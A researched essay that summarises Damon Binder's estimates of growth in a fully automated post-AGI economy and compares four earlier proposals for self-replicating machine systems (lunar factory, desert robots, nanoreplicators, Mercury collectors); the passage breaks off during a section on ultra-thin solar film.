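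Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series posted on LessWrong under the name djbinder. He gives a shorter account in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder assumes that AGI exists and that all other technology stays as it is, then works out what would follow.

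### The fastest growth in an economy with two industries

Binder's method goes back to the economist Wassily Leontief, who in the 1930s began tabulating what each industry buys from every other. The US government still publishes these input-output tables. They show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and companion tables show what buildings and equipment each industry owns. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was off by only a couple of percentage points.

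The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the maximum growth rate of an economy described in this way. Suppose there are only two industries, machine-making and electricity generation, and both use the same kind of machine. A machine in a factory makes one new machine a year and uses 2 units of electricity. A machine in a power station supplies 6 units a year. One machine in twenty wears out each year.

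A stock of 100 machines grows fastest with 75 in the works and 25 in power stations. The 25 supply 150 units of electricity, exactly what the 75 need, and the works makes 75 machines a year. Five of these replace worn-out machines, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.70 a year and doubles in about a year. With 90 machines in the works and 10 in power stations, there is only enough electricity to run 30 of the 90, and growth falls to 0.25 a year. With 50 in each, the power stations produce more electricity than the works can use, and growth is 0.45 a year.

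If a machine in a power station supplies only 2 units a year, the best split becomes 50 and 50, growth falls to 0.45, and doubling takes 18 months. Growth slows even though nothing has run out, because more of the machines have to supply electricity and fewer are left to make machines.

With more industries, the same balance has to hold for every good:

output = amount used up in production + amount replacing worn-out equipment + growth rate × amount in use as equipment

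The maximum growth rate is the highest at which some mix of industries can meet this condition for all goods at once. In the example, the works makes 75 machines, of which 5 replace existing ones and 70 add to the stock.

### American industry without workers

Binder applied this to about 400 American industries, using 2017 tables. The model assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers, but that each industry otherwise uses the same materials and equipment per unit of output as in 2017. It sets the price of a robot body at $30,000 and takes the computing needed to replace a worker from Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. To find the maximum rate, Binder assumed that all output goes into expansion and people consume nothing.

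The table shows how the growth rate changes as Binder adds costs and delays. Plants run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, except during maintenance.

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Industry has to build the robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
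| Equipment takes a month to start work, and buildings six months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Today's economy takes decades to double. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces things that have worn out, because a new factory is no use without people to work in it. An economy that manufactures its own workers can keep adding factories, and would be a self-replicating system with full closure. Its output would be very different from today's, with machinery making up 17% instead of 1%.

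Binder says in the article that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without significantly changing the growth rate. But in his longer study, a tenfold cost increase lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

Other choices make the estimate too low. American methods save labour by using a lot of equipment, which is a disadvantage when labour is cheap and equipment limits growth. For this reason, the maximum growth rate that Binder calculates from American tables has more than halved since 1947. When he removes offices and other things that only human workers need, allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and brings back some older methods, the economy doubles in four to eight months. He does not repeat his fuel estimates for this mix. Older plants often burned more fuel for the same output, so this mix might use up the fuel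 sooner.

### Fuel for a second set of factories

Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, but fuel is gone once it has burned. Binder therefore estimates how much fuel it took to build the world's existing capital (its buildings, machines and infrastructure) and assumes that building the same amount again would take as much fuel.

By the end of 2024, companies had extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remained. Investment has averaged about a quarter of world output and uses 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the economy as a whole. From this, Binder estimates that roughly a third of the extracted oil, or 500 billion barrels, went into the capital that exists today. Building the same amount of capital again would bring total oil use to between 700 and 1,000 billion barrels, because transport, plastics and heating would also use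 oil while people and robots did the work.

| Fuel | Extracted so far | Left to extract | Needed to double the capital stock | Needed for five times | Needed for ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 1,500 | 700–1,000 | 2,500–3,500 | far more than remains |
| Gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 75 | 300 | 675 |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 400 | over 9,600 | 130 | 520 | 1,170 |

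The coal figures count only the coal that goes into making the capital, at Binder's 130 billion tonnes for each set.

Binder gives three different estimates of how much growth oil could support. In an appendix, he says that oil cannot support much more than twice today's capital stock. In the main text, he says that a fourfold increase would largely exhaust it, and in the article he says that cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown "severalfold". The fourfold figure matches a calculation that leaves out transport and other uses. If each additional copy of today's capital stock took 500 billion barrels, three more copies would use all 1,500 billion. At 700 to 1,000 billion barrels per copy, the oil would run out when the capital stock reached about 2.5 to 3 times its present size. An economy that doubles every year would reach the twofold and fourfold limits only one year apart.

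The estimate of 500 billion barrels is uncertain. If a quarter of output takes 1.5 to 2 times the average energy, it accounts for 38 to 50% of the oil rather than a third, which would raise the estimate to between 590 and 790 billion barrels. But one reader of the series pointed out that much of what people built with that oil is now scrap, which nobody would need to copy. Private buildings and equipment in the United States are worth about two and a half years of the country's output. If the ratio is similar worldwide, building a new set at the same 1.5 to 2 times the average energy use would take roughly four or five years of present oil use, or 140 to 185 billion barrels. This is probably too low, because national accounts value old assets at less than their replacement cost. It still suggests that oil might last for more growth than Binder expects.

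Gas would last longer because people have used only about 16% of the recoverable total. Binder estimates that gas supply becomes a serious constraint when the economy reaches eight to ten times its present size. His estimate counts resources as well as reserves. Proven reserves alone, about 220 trillion cubic metres, would be enough for about four times today's capital at the rate of use he assumes.

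Coal is the most plentiful of the three fuels, although an economy ten times the size of today's would need slightly more than today's proved reserves. The best deposits are much easier to mine than the rest. Surface mines in Wyoming and Montana produce 29 tonnes for each hour a miner works, compared with 2.4 tonnes in underground mines in the Appalachians. But coal mining is such a small part of the economy that even if it took twenty times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.71.

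Warming would limit the use of coal before supply did. Burning the 1,170 billion tonnes in the table would release about 2,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The UN climate panel's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this would warm the world by roughly another 1°C, on top of the warming from oil, gas and everything people consumed in the meantime. If the economy doubled every year, most of the emissions from coal would come within about four years.

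### Why electricity makes growth slower

An economy that stopped burning fuel would have to run almost entirely on electricity. Binder assumes that a unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel. He then rebuilds the power industry in his model using one energy source at a time, with projected costs for 2030. All the growth rates in the table start from the 0.79 he calculated earlier, before accounting for delays and consumption.

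| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas extraction needing 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas extraction needing 10 times the capital | 0.41 | 20 months |

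Depletion would therefore slow growth well before fuel ran out. If the only aim were speed, it would make sense to keep burning fuel until extracting oil and gas took around eight or nine times as much capital as it does now, and then switch to solar power with batteries.

A reader objected that four hours of batteries would not get a grid through the night, and Binder agreed. More batteries would slow growth further. His main estimate also looks optimistic for an economy without fossil fuels. To allow for new energy sources, he doubles the capital that mining and fuel extraction need, which lowers the growth rate only to 0.70, whereas solar power with batteries lowers it to 0.45. In the article, he says that at today's production costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

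Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder leaves out offices and other capital that only serves human workers, and the slowdown is larger. This leaner economy doubles in about 7 months on today's energy supply (growing at 1.15 a year) and in about 17 months on solar power (growing at 0.48 a year).

The reason is the energy payback time. Today's power industry can generate enough electricity to reproduce its own equipment in about a month, because most of the energy comes from fuel and little goes into building the plant. Solar power has a payback time of 1.57 years in these tables, which alone limits growth to 0.64 a year. At a growth rate of 0.48 a year, about three quarters of all electricity (0.48 × 1.57) would go into building more power supply. In the fossil-fuelled economy the share is about a tenth.

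Energy does little to slow growth while fuel is plentiful. Even if energy were free, the fossil-fuelled economy's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because it would still need steel and machine tools. Energy becomes the main limit once the economy runs on today's solar panels, and panels that took less energy to make would loosen that limit.

### The first few years

An economy could not grow this fast from the day AGI arrived, since it would have few robots and not nearly enough machine tools. Binder modelled the transition, starting from today's American economy. In the model, investors bid for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods become more expensive at first, and factories might hire more people for a while. Within a few years there are tens of millions of robots.

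Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then doubles again in about two. It doubles more slowly than most other industries that matter for growth because it is already large and needs a lot of capital per unit of output. If all plants ran around the clock, the first doubling would take 2.4 years, but a realistic delay between starting to build something and using it would bring this back to about four.

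World electricity generation grew by 2.7% in 2025, a pace that would double it in about 26 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year. China came closest to that rate among large countries in the 2000s, when it doubled its generation in about six years with human workers and mostly coal. Doubling in four years therefore seems physically possible for an economy with abundant robot labour.

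This is less likely in practice, because Binder's model assumes that a planner invests in the right industries from the start and that no one waits for permits. But the model keeps people's consumption at its present level, so the growth does not depend on making anyone poorer.

### A rougher estimate of the same speed

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had already suggested in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, that robots could double in number in about a year. They expect three stages. First, AI tells human workers what to do and how to do it better. Then robots replace the workers. Finally, very small machines build things atom by atom, and their number might double in days or weeks.

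Davidson and Hadshar estimated the doubling time of the robot stage in two ways. The first uses American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would take about two years to produce value equal to their capital. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. The second uses a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But today's robot makers spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years, and a rapidly growing industry would have to recover it much sooner. Adjusting for this and for cheaper AI labour gives a doubling time of about a year.

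The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought thanks him and a colleague for suggesting the calculation from factory capital, so the two results are not fully independent. That calculation also covers only manufacturing, not mines and power stations, which need more capital relative to their output.

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit how many robots the Earth can support. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each ran on 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. Binder assumes about 1 kilowatt per robot, which would reduce the number to 10 trillion. Reaching 10 trillion from the roughly 100,000 humanoid robots that existed in 2025 would still take more than 25 doublings.

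Fuel could become a problem much earlier. Davidson and Hadshar think AI-directed human workers might raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. If oil use rose in proportion, the remaining 1,500 billion barrels would last about four years. Davidson and Hadshar do not discuss how the economy would replace that oil.

### Synthetic fuel and computer chips

Some of Binder's readers thought his limits were too strict. One pointed out that companies can turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, so an economy could keep using oil products after oil ran out. South Africa has made motor fuel from coal since the 1950s. Binder replied that his oil limit applies only to today's production methods and that there are plenty of substitutes.

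Synthetic fuel made from coal would help, but probably not for long. A tonne of coal yields at most about two barrels. Replacing the 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil needed for one more set of capital would take 350 to 500 billion tonnes of coal, about as much as people have mined in all of history. Making and burning the synthetic fuel would also emit far more carbon dioxide than using oil. Electric trucks and furnaces would usually be a better use of the same effort.

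One reader suspected that advanced chips would limit growth more than anything else, because chip factories are very complicated and slow to build. djbinder answered that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that industry can make up for long construction times by starting more factories earlier. He conceded that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. He also said that growth could slow considerably if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as he assumes.

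Binder is probably right about an economy that has already doubled several times, since it would have had time to build the factories. He is less convincing about the first few years. Data centres account for only about 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy, but a component can be hard to get even when it makes up a small share of costs. AI companies can afford high-bandwidth memory, for example, but are already short of it.

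### Jobs that machines can't do

Binder argues that people who lose their jobs to automation could do any work that machines can't do. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before there were too few workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people can learn the tasks machines can't do and are in the right place to do them. If humans still had to do one task in three, production could only triple before labour became scarce, which is about the level at which Binder expects oil to run short. If humans had to do only one task in twenty, oil would run short first.

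Many economists expect growth to remain slow. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's forecast that AI will add about 1% to American GDP over ten years, but says the forecast essentially assumes that AI stays as capable as it was in 2023. The forecast does not contradict Binder's own estimate, which applies only if machines can do nearly all physical and mental work. He acknowledges that economists may be right that machines will not become that capable.

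The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that rich countries already find it hard to sustain 3% growth, which makes much higher rates less plausible. Binder answers that today's rates come from an economy that cannot manufacture workers. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* agrees that basic growth models predict acceleration once AI has automated all labour, but notes that something besides labour may also be holding growth down. Binder's tables would show a general shortage of steel or electricity, but not a legal obstacle or a scarce part that costs very little.

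A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, since Binder himself writes that AI systems are not yet close to AGI and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

The later AGI arrives, the less oil would be left. The world uses about 37 billion barrels a year. At that rate, around 1,300 billion recoverable barrels would remain at the start of 2030, enough for at least one doubling by Binder's estimate. By 2050 fewer than 600 billion would remain, too few for even one doubling. If AGI came that late, an automated economy would have to rely on gas, coal or electricity from the beginning, unless new methods had made more oil worth extracting.

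## Four earlier estimates of self-replicating systems, 1980 to 2013

The automated economy in Binder's model would copy all of industry at once. Between 1980 and 2013, other researchers proposed smaller systems designed to copy themselves: a factory on the Moon, a colony of robots in the desert, microscopic machines that feed on living things, and a mining operation on Mercury. Nobody has built any of them, but the researchers published enough numbers to check whether energy would determine how fast the systems could copy themselves.

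The shortest copying time for a system that supplies its own energy is its energy payback time. Per kilogram, this means

shortest copying time = energy to make a kilogram of the system ÷ power per kilogram of the system

If a kilogram takes 100 megajoules to make and the system collects 10 watts per kilogram of its own mass, a copy takes at least 10 million seconds, nearly four months. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* growing on sugar needs about 48 megajoules per kilogram, and that proposed factories that would build things molecule by molecule would need 0.1 to 100. Aluminium, at 76 megajoules per kilogram, is in the same range. Bacteria can double in 15 to 20 minutes because they take in a great deal of power for their weight and start from sugar rather than rock.

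### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a lunar factory that would build more lunar factories. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the results. The team gave the rising cost of fossil fuels and the depletion of rich ores as reasons to build the factory, so they saw self-replicating machines as a way around depletion.

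They also wanted to make very large projects possible from a small start. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a NASA working group's example of a 100-tonne plant that makes solar cells on the Moon. Without copying itself, the plant would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of cells. If the number of plants first doubled every year for 13 years, there would be 8,192 of them, and together they could make the same amount in about nine months.

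The team's factory also starts as a 100-tonne "seed". Some robots pave a floor, while others strip soil from a pit around it and tip the soil into hoppers. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, a chemical plant then extracts the useful elements and returns the waste to the pit. Other machines make parts from the elements and assemble them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a roof of solar cells, 3 or 4 metres above the ground, that supplies all the electricity and expands as the factory grows.

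The seed needs about 1.7 megawatts, and the cells yield about 150 watts per square metre, so the roof has to cover about 11,000 square metres, a circle roughly 120 metres across. Since the roof is no larger than the floor, the factory has to be spread thinly to collect enough sunlight, with an average of only 9 kilograms of equipment per square metre.

The team aimed for one copy a year. A 1.7-megawatt supply running for a year provides 540 megajoules for each kilogram of the copy, or half that if the factory shuts down during the two-week lunar nights. If a kilogram took only 100 megajoules to make, the same power could produce a copy in about ten weeks of continuous running. The power supply therefore allows quite wasteful methods, and a one-year copying time does not look unreasonable on energy grounds.

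### How much soil full closure takes

Closure was a harder problem than power. The team tested whether the factory could get all its chemical elements from lunar soil by calculating, for each element,

soil needed per kilogram of product = share of the element in the product ÷ (share in the soil × share recovered)

Lunar soil is about 6.8% aluminium. If the plant recovers 93% of it, a machine that is 10% aluminium needs only 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. But the soil contains 14 parts per million of copper, so a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms. The same soil can supply every element, so the scarcest one determines the total soil needed. The table shows the team's results for three lists of ingredients.

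| What the factory makes | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram for full materials closure |
|---|---|---|
| The average output of American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| The average non-fuel materials people use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Parts designed for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil is enough for more than 90% closure. Nearly all the digging is for the last few percent, so the team suggested bringing those materials from Earth as "vitamins".

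Closure also affects how much energy a factory needs. Suppose it takes 1 megajoule to dig up and process a kilogram of soil, which is less than it takes to melt rock. Full closure then adds 45 megajoules for each kilogram of the specially designed factory, but about 3,000 for each kilogram of one with the ingredients of American industry. With 1.7 megawatts for 100 tonnes, or 17 watts per kilogram, the second factory would need more than five years just to process the soil for one copy of itself. Importing vitamins would avoid most of this, but the imports have to grow with the factory. If they made up 5% of each copy's weight, ten doublings would take over 5,000 tonnes of supplies from Earth.

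These results cover only materials, and a factory with pure silicon may still be unable to make a computer chip. For parts, the team argued in general terms that industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, so some finite set of machines can do so. This is true, but such a set might have to weigh more than 100 tonnes. Each machine added to fill a gap may need parts that require further machines, and the list stays finite only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

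### Solar panels from desert soil

Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a similar system on Earth in *Exponential growth of large self-reproducing machine systems* (1995). Robots called auxons, from the Greek for "to grow", would tend a solar array in the desert. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, digging robots would scrape up an inch of soil, and others would carry it to electric ovens that extract metals such as iron and aluminium. More robots would then turn the materials into panels and machine parts. Once the array was large enough, it could stop growing and produce electricity or fresh water, or control greenhouse gases.

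Freitas and Merkle describe mobile robots 10 to 30 centimetres long, about one for every 10 square metres, that run on a grid of electrified ceramic tracks. The system heats desert soil with carbon at up to 2,300°C to extract the soil's ten most common elements. The chemicals used in this process consist of the same ten elements, so the system can make its own. The robot population doubles every three to six months.

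Lackner and Wendt avoided rare elements because processing much more soil than the colony uses would raise its energy needs and slow its growth, the same problem that full closure causes on the Moon. Even so, their doubling time requires the panels to generate, in about four to nine months, as much energy as it takes to make the panels, ovens, tracks and robots. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate just the energy used to make them.

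The chemistry might also be difficult. Lackner and Wendt acknowledged that hydrogen could easily leak from the equipment at 1,800°C, and Freitas and Merkle add that it could explode in air. Other designers preferred to dissolve the soil in acid, which works at lower temperatures and produces much less waste heat. More seriously, the paper lists the elements in the soil but not those in the robots, furnaces and chip-making equipment. Without the second list, nobody can tell whether ten elements are enough, or how much energy a complete colony would take to build.

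The physicist Freeman Dyson had inspired the proposal with an imaginary rock-eating machine that runs on desert sunlight. In a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Dyson says the machine produces no waste heat because it uses only energy that would have warmed the desert air anyway. This is nearly right, although dark panels absorb more sunlight than pale sand. Machines powered by fuel add all their heat to what the Sun provides.

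### Replicators that heat the planet

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how much energy supply would matter for microscopic machines that turn plants and animals into copies of themselves, a scenario known in nanotechnology as the "gray goo" problem. Such machines would get both carbon and chemical energy from living things.

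Freitas estimated that a minimal replicator would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else limited growth, a population starting from one machine weighing 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.

Heat would stop this long before the end. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules, a figure from the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to warm up to radiate faster. The shortest time for the final doubling is therefore

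time = heat released in the final doubling ÷ (heat the Earth radiates at the higher temperature − heat from sunlight)

The table gives approximate results from this formula. Without replicators, the average temperature in this simple model is about 8°C.

| Average temperature of the Earth's surface | Shortest time for the final doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C | 20 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 7 weeks |
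| 100°C | 2 weeks |

Replicators that spread faster make the planet hotter and are easier to detect. Above 100°C, living things boil, which would also make them harder for the machines to consume. Freitas concluded that replicators could destroy the biosphere in 20 months with only about 4°C of warming, and that people watching for them would have time to respond.

Freitas's estimate of 20 months is probably too long, because his calculation uses more energy than the replicators could obtain. He assumes they would use 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth, or about 5 × 10²³ joules in total. By his own figure, burning all of that matter would release only about 10²³ joules. With 4°C of warming, the Earth could radiate that much extra heat in about four months. The replicators could also use sunlight, but most of that energy would heat the Earth anyway. They could spread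 faster without more warming if they wasted less energy. At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the same warming would allow them to spread a thousand times faster, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

The relationship between speed and heat is more reliable than the dates. It applies to any system on Earth that grows by burning fuel, whatever the size of its machines. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, had already used the planet's heat balance to calculate a limit on the total mass of nanorobots that could be active at once.

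### Taking Mercury apart

In space, a growing system could collect far more sunlight than the Earth receives. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) concluded that a civilisation could launch all its probes to other galaxies with about six hours of the Sun's entire output. To collect that output, it would dismantle Mercury and turn the material into a swarm of solar collectors.

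The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine rock and launch it into orbit, where other machines make it into more collectors. These send their power back to Mercury, so the next batch of rock leaves faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that

- a third of the sunlight reaches Mercury as usable power;
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting rock, at 9 megajoules per kilogram;
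- half the rock is suitable for collectors;
- it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors in the right orbit.

On these assumptions, the planet is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

Energy has little to do with this result. Sunlight at Mercury is about 9,200 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors supplies about 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power can lift 34 kilograms of rock a second. The collectors weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, so the rock lifted in a year is enough to make about 137 square kilometres of them. Each collector therefore takes less than three days to supply the energy used to make it.

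If it takes *D* years to turn energy into working collectors, the growth formula *r* × *T* = 1 becomes

*r* × *T* = exp(−*r* × *D*)

because the energy for today's new collectors came from the smaller swarm of *D* years ago. With a payback time of three days and a delay of five years, *r* is about 1 a year and the swarm doubles roughly every eight months. If *D* were six months, the whole job would take five or six years. With no delay at all it would take less than four months, if heat were not a problem. Nearly all of the 31 years comes from a delay that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed rather than calculated. They chose it to be conservative, and say the details hardly matter because exponential growth finishes the job in a few cycles anyway.

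Heat would limit how fast Mercury could be taken apart, though. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, calculates that if all the Sun's power ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvins. The rock melts at around 2,000 kelvins, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000. If the machinery turns half its power into heat, the lifting would take about 50 years at 4,000 kelvins and 850 years at 2,000. Armstrong and Sandberg's machinery is less efficient, so with it the lifting could take up to nine times longer.

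This is a serious objection to dismantling the whole planet, but not to building the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg spread half of Mercury's mass over a sphere around the Sun, which makes the collectors as heavy as iron sheets half a millimetre thick. But they say the most likely design is a film about 0.001 millimetres thick on a light frame. The film alone would need 1/500 as much iron. One of the two has since come to prefer light foil collectors, which would need material from only the largest asteroids.

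A Dyson swarm might also take much longer to start than Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions imply. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* estimates that a swarm based around Mars could match the world's 2019 power use of 18.35 TW within fifty years, while Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions give that much power in about 11 years. Both figures are for the stage when waste heat on the planet is still easy to manage.

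### Calculated and assumed energy

| | Lunar factory (1980) | Desert robots (1995) | Microscopic replicators (2000) | Mercury collectors (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy source | Sunlight | Sunlight | Living matter | Sunlight |
| Starting size | 100 tonnes | A colony of robots 10–30 cm long, with panels and ovens | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg | 1 km² of panels, plus mining and launch machinery |
| Starting power | 1.7 MW | About 40 watts per square metre with today's panels | About 2 × 10⁻¹² watts | 3 GW |
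| Copying or doubling time | 1 year | 3–6 months | 100 seconds at first, then weeks or months | About 8 months |
| Main limit | Closure | Energy payback and closure | Waste heat | Five-year delay, then waste heat |
| Calculated | Soil and power needed | Chemistry for separating ten elements | Temperature for a given speed | Growth from power and lifting energy |
| Assumed | Copying time, and that 100 tonnes of machines can make all their own parts | That ten elements are enough | 100 MJ per kilogram | Efficiency, delay and full automation |

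None of the four designs has a complete energy budget worked out from a full list of parts. Freitas's heat limit comes closest to a physical law, because it depends on no details of the machines beyond the heat they release. The lunar study has the most thorough engineering, but its copying time was a target that the power supply had to meet.

Energy more clearly limits the speed of copying in an older design by Freitas. In 1980 he described a fusion-powered space probe that would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it could collect fuel only slowly, according to Armstrong and Sandberg. The solar designs don't have to wait for fuel, and by their designers' figures they would all double in a year or less.

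### What people have built since

The lunar study team said in *Conclusions and Recommendations* that engineers could start immediately on a simple demonstration in which one robot assembles another from supplied parts. A later forecast quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* was for partly self-replicating pilot plants on the Moon and in space by 2000, with doubling times as short as two months, but such plants still don't exist.

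Simple demonstrations of self-replication exist. In 2005, engineers at Cornell University showed a robot made of four cubes that assembled a copy of itself in a few minutes. People supplied the cubes, each with its own motor and electronics, and the robot drew electricity from the surface it stood on. In 2008, a 3D printer called RepRap made the plastic parts for another RepRap, but people had to buy the motors and chips and put the machine together.

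More recent machines also start from finished parts. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University demonstrated rod-shaped robots that join into larger robots and grow by attaching more rods, but people have to make the rods. Figure, an American company, said the same year that its humanoid robots would help build more humanoids on its production line. This would automate some assembly, but not the supply of motors, batteries and chips. Binder's 2026 model avoids the problem by starting with an entire economy that already makes everything it needs.

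The forum post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a much smaller system, a machine shop that weighs 50 kilograms and fits in a cubic metre. According to the discussion there, the missing part is an AI that can run it. Robots still need people for jobs such as changing worn cutting tools and clearing away tangled strips of metal. Better AI might solve this, but a small workshop would still have to import its chips.

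*Are self replicating machines feasible* calls nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue. Matter and information have been the obstacles in demonstrations so far. Sockets and batteries supplied all the power the machines needed, but none of them could make its own motors and electronics from raw materials. This is only weak evidence that energy would not limit a complete system, since nobody has built one that could grow large enough to need more power than its supply could provide.

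## How fast a solar-powered system could copy itself

Davidson and Hadshar, at Forethought, suggested that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. One reader objected that solar power would not allow it. According to published estimates, solar panels take one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and one study found that a wind turbine in Brazil took about half a year. The reader argued that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself in less than a year because it has to make the panels for its copy. The system would also have to build energy storage, since aluminium smelters and chip factories can't shut down whenever clouds pass. The reader therefore expected copying to take years.

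This is nearly right for today's panels, since panels that take a year to generate the energy used to make them could double in number in about 250 days at best. But another reader replied that no physical law prevents a panel from generating that energy in a day or two, and that duckweed, a small floating plant, already doubles about that fast on sunlight. The first reader mostly accepted this. Solar cells can become at most a few times more efficient, so most of the improvement would have to come from making panels with less energy. The first reader expected that improvement to end when panels became too fragile to survive a windstorm.

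In the fourth part of his series, posted in June 2026, Binder estimated how short the energy payback time could become. He assumed AGI, plentiful robots and decades of further engineering, but no machines that build things atom by atom. Under these assumptions, his solar power system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days and could double in about two weeks. Binder expects an automated economy using present methods to double roughly once a year.

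### The least energy a material can take

Separating iron from the oxygen in its ore takes a minimum amount of energy, however good the furnace is. Chemists can calculate this minimum for any material from standard tables of Gibbs free energy.

| Material | Energy used today (MJ per kg) | Chemical minimum (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
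| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |

The minimum energy needed to produce copper is negative because copper ore usually contains sulphur, and burning the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the copper takes. Miners still use a lot of energy because they have to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

The figures for today's energy use include the heat that power stations waste, so they overstate the room for improvement. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires more elaborate equipment, which takes energy to build.

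Using less material can save much more energy than switching to a different material. The energy per kilogram mostly varies by a factor of ten or so between materials, but one layer of a panel can be a thousand times thinner than another. Binder therefore made every part as light as he thought it could be while still working for a year.

### A panel as thin as paper

The result looks more like the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over soil than like a solar panel. Robots would unroll it across the ground and fasten it with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which is enough to absorb about 99% of the light it can use. The whole film is under a tenth of a millimetre thick. With its staples, it weighs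 about 100 grams per square metre, which is slightly more than office paper and roughly a hundredth of the weight of a glass panel.

Most of the weight of today's solar panels helps them survive outdoors for 25 years. Making that material is a poor use of energy in a system that doubles every few weeks, because nearly all its panels are new at any given time.

| Part of the film | Energy to make it (MJ per square metre) |
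|---|---|
| Plastic sheets | 1.90 |
| Aluminium oxide layers that keep out moisture | 1.20 |
| Forming the sheets and bonding the layers | 0.32 |
| Perovskite | 0.29 |
| Staples, electrical contacts and other layers | 0.37 |
| Total | 4.08 |

A good site averages 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. The film converts 25% of this under test conditions, and dust, heat and wiring losses reduce the output by a fifth, to 40 watts. At that rate, the film takes 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days, to generate the 4.08 megajoules embodied in each square metre. A panel with the same output would take a year if it embodied about 1,260 megajoules per square metre, roughly 300 times as much.

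### Storage and transmission

This power is available only in the desert during the day. With the cables that gather the current and the converters that raise its voltage included, the payback time is 1.7 days. Today's best converters use silicon carbide, but its crystals grow too slowly for a system meant to copy itself quickly, so Binder chose ordinary silicon, which makes the converter heavier.

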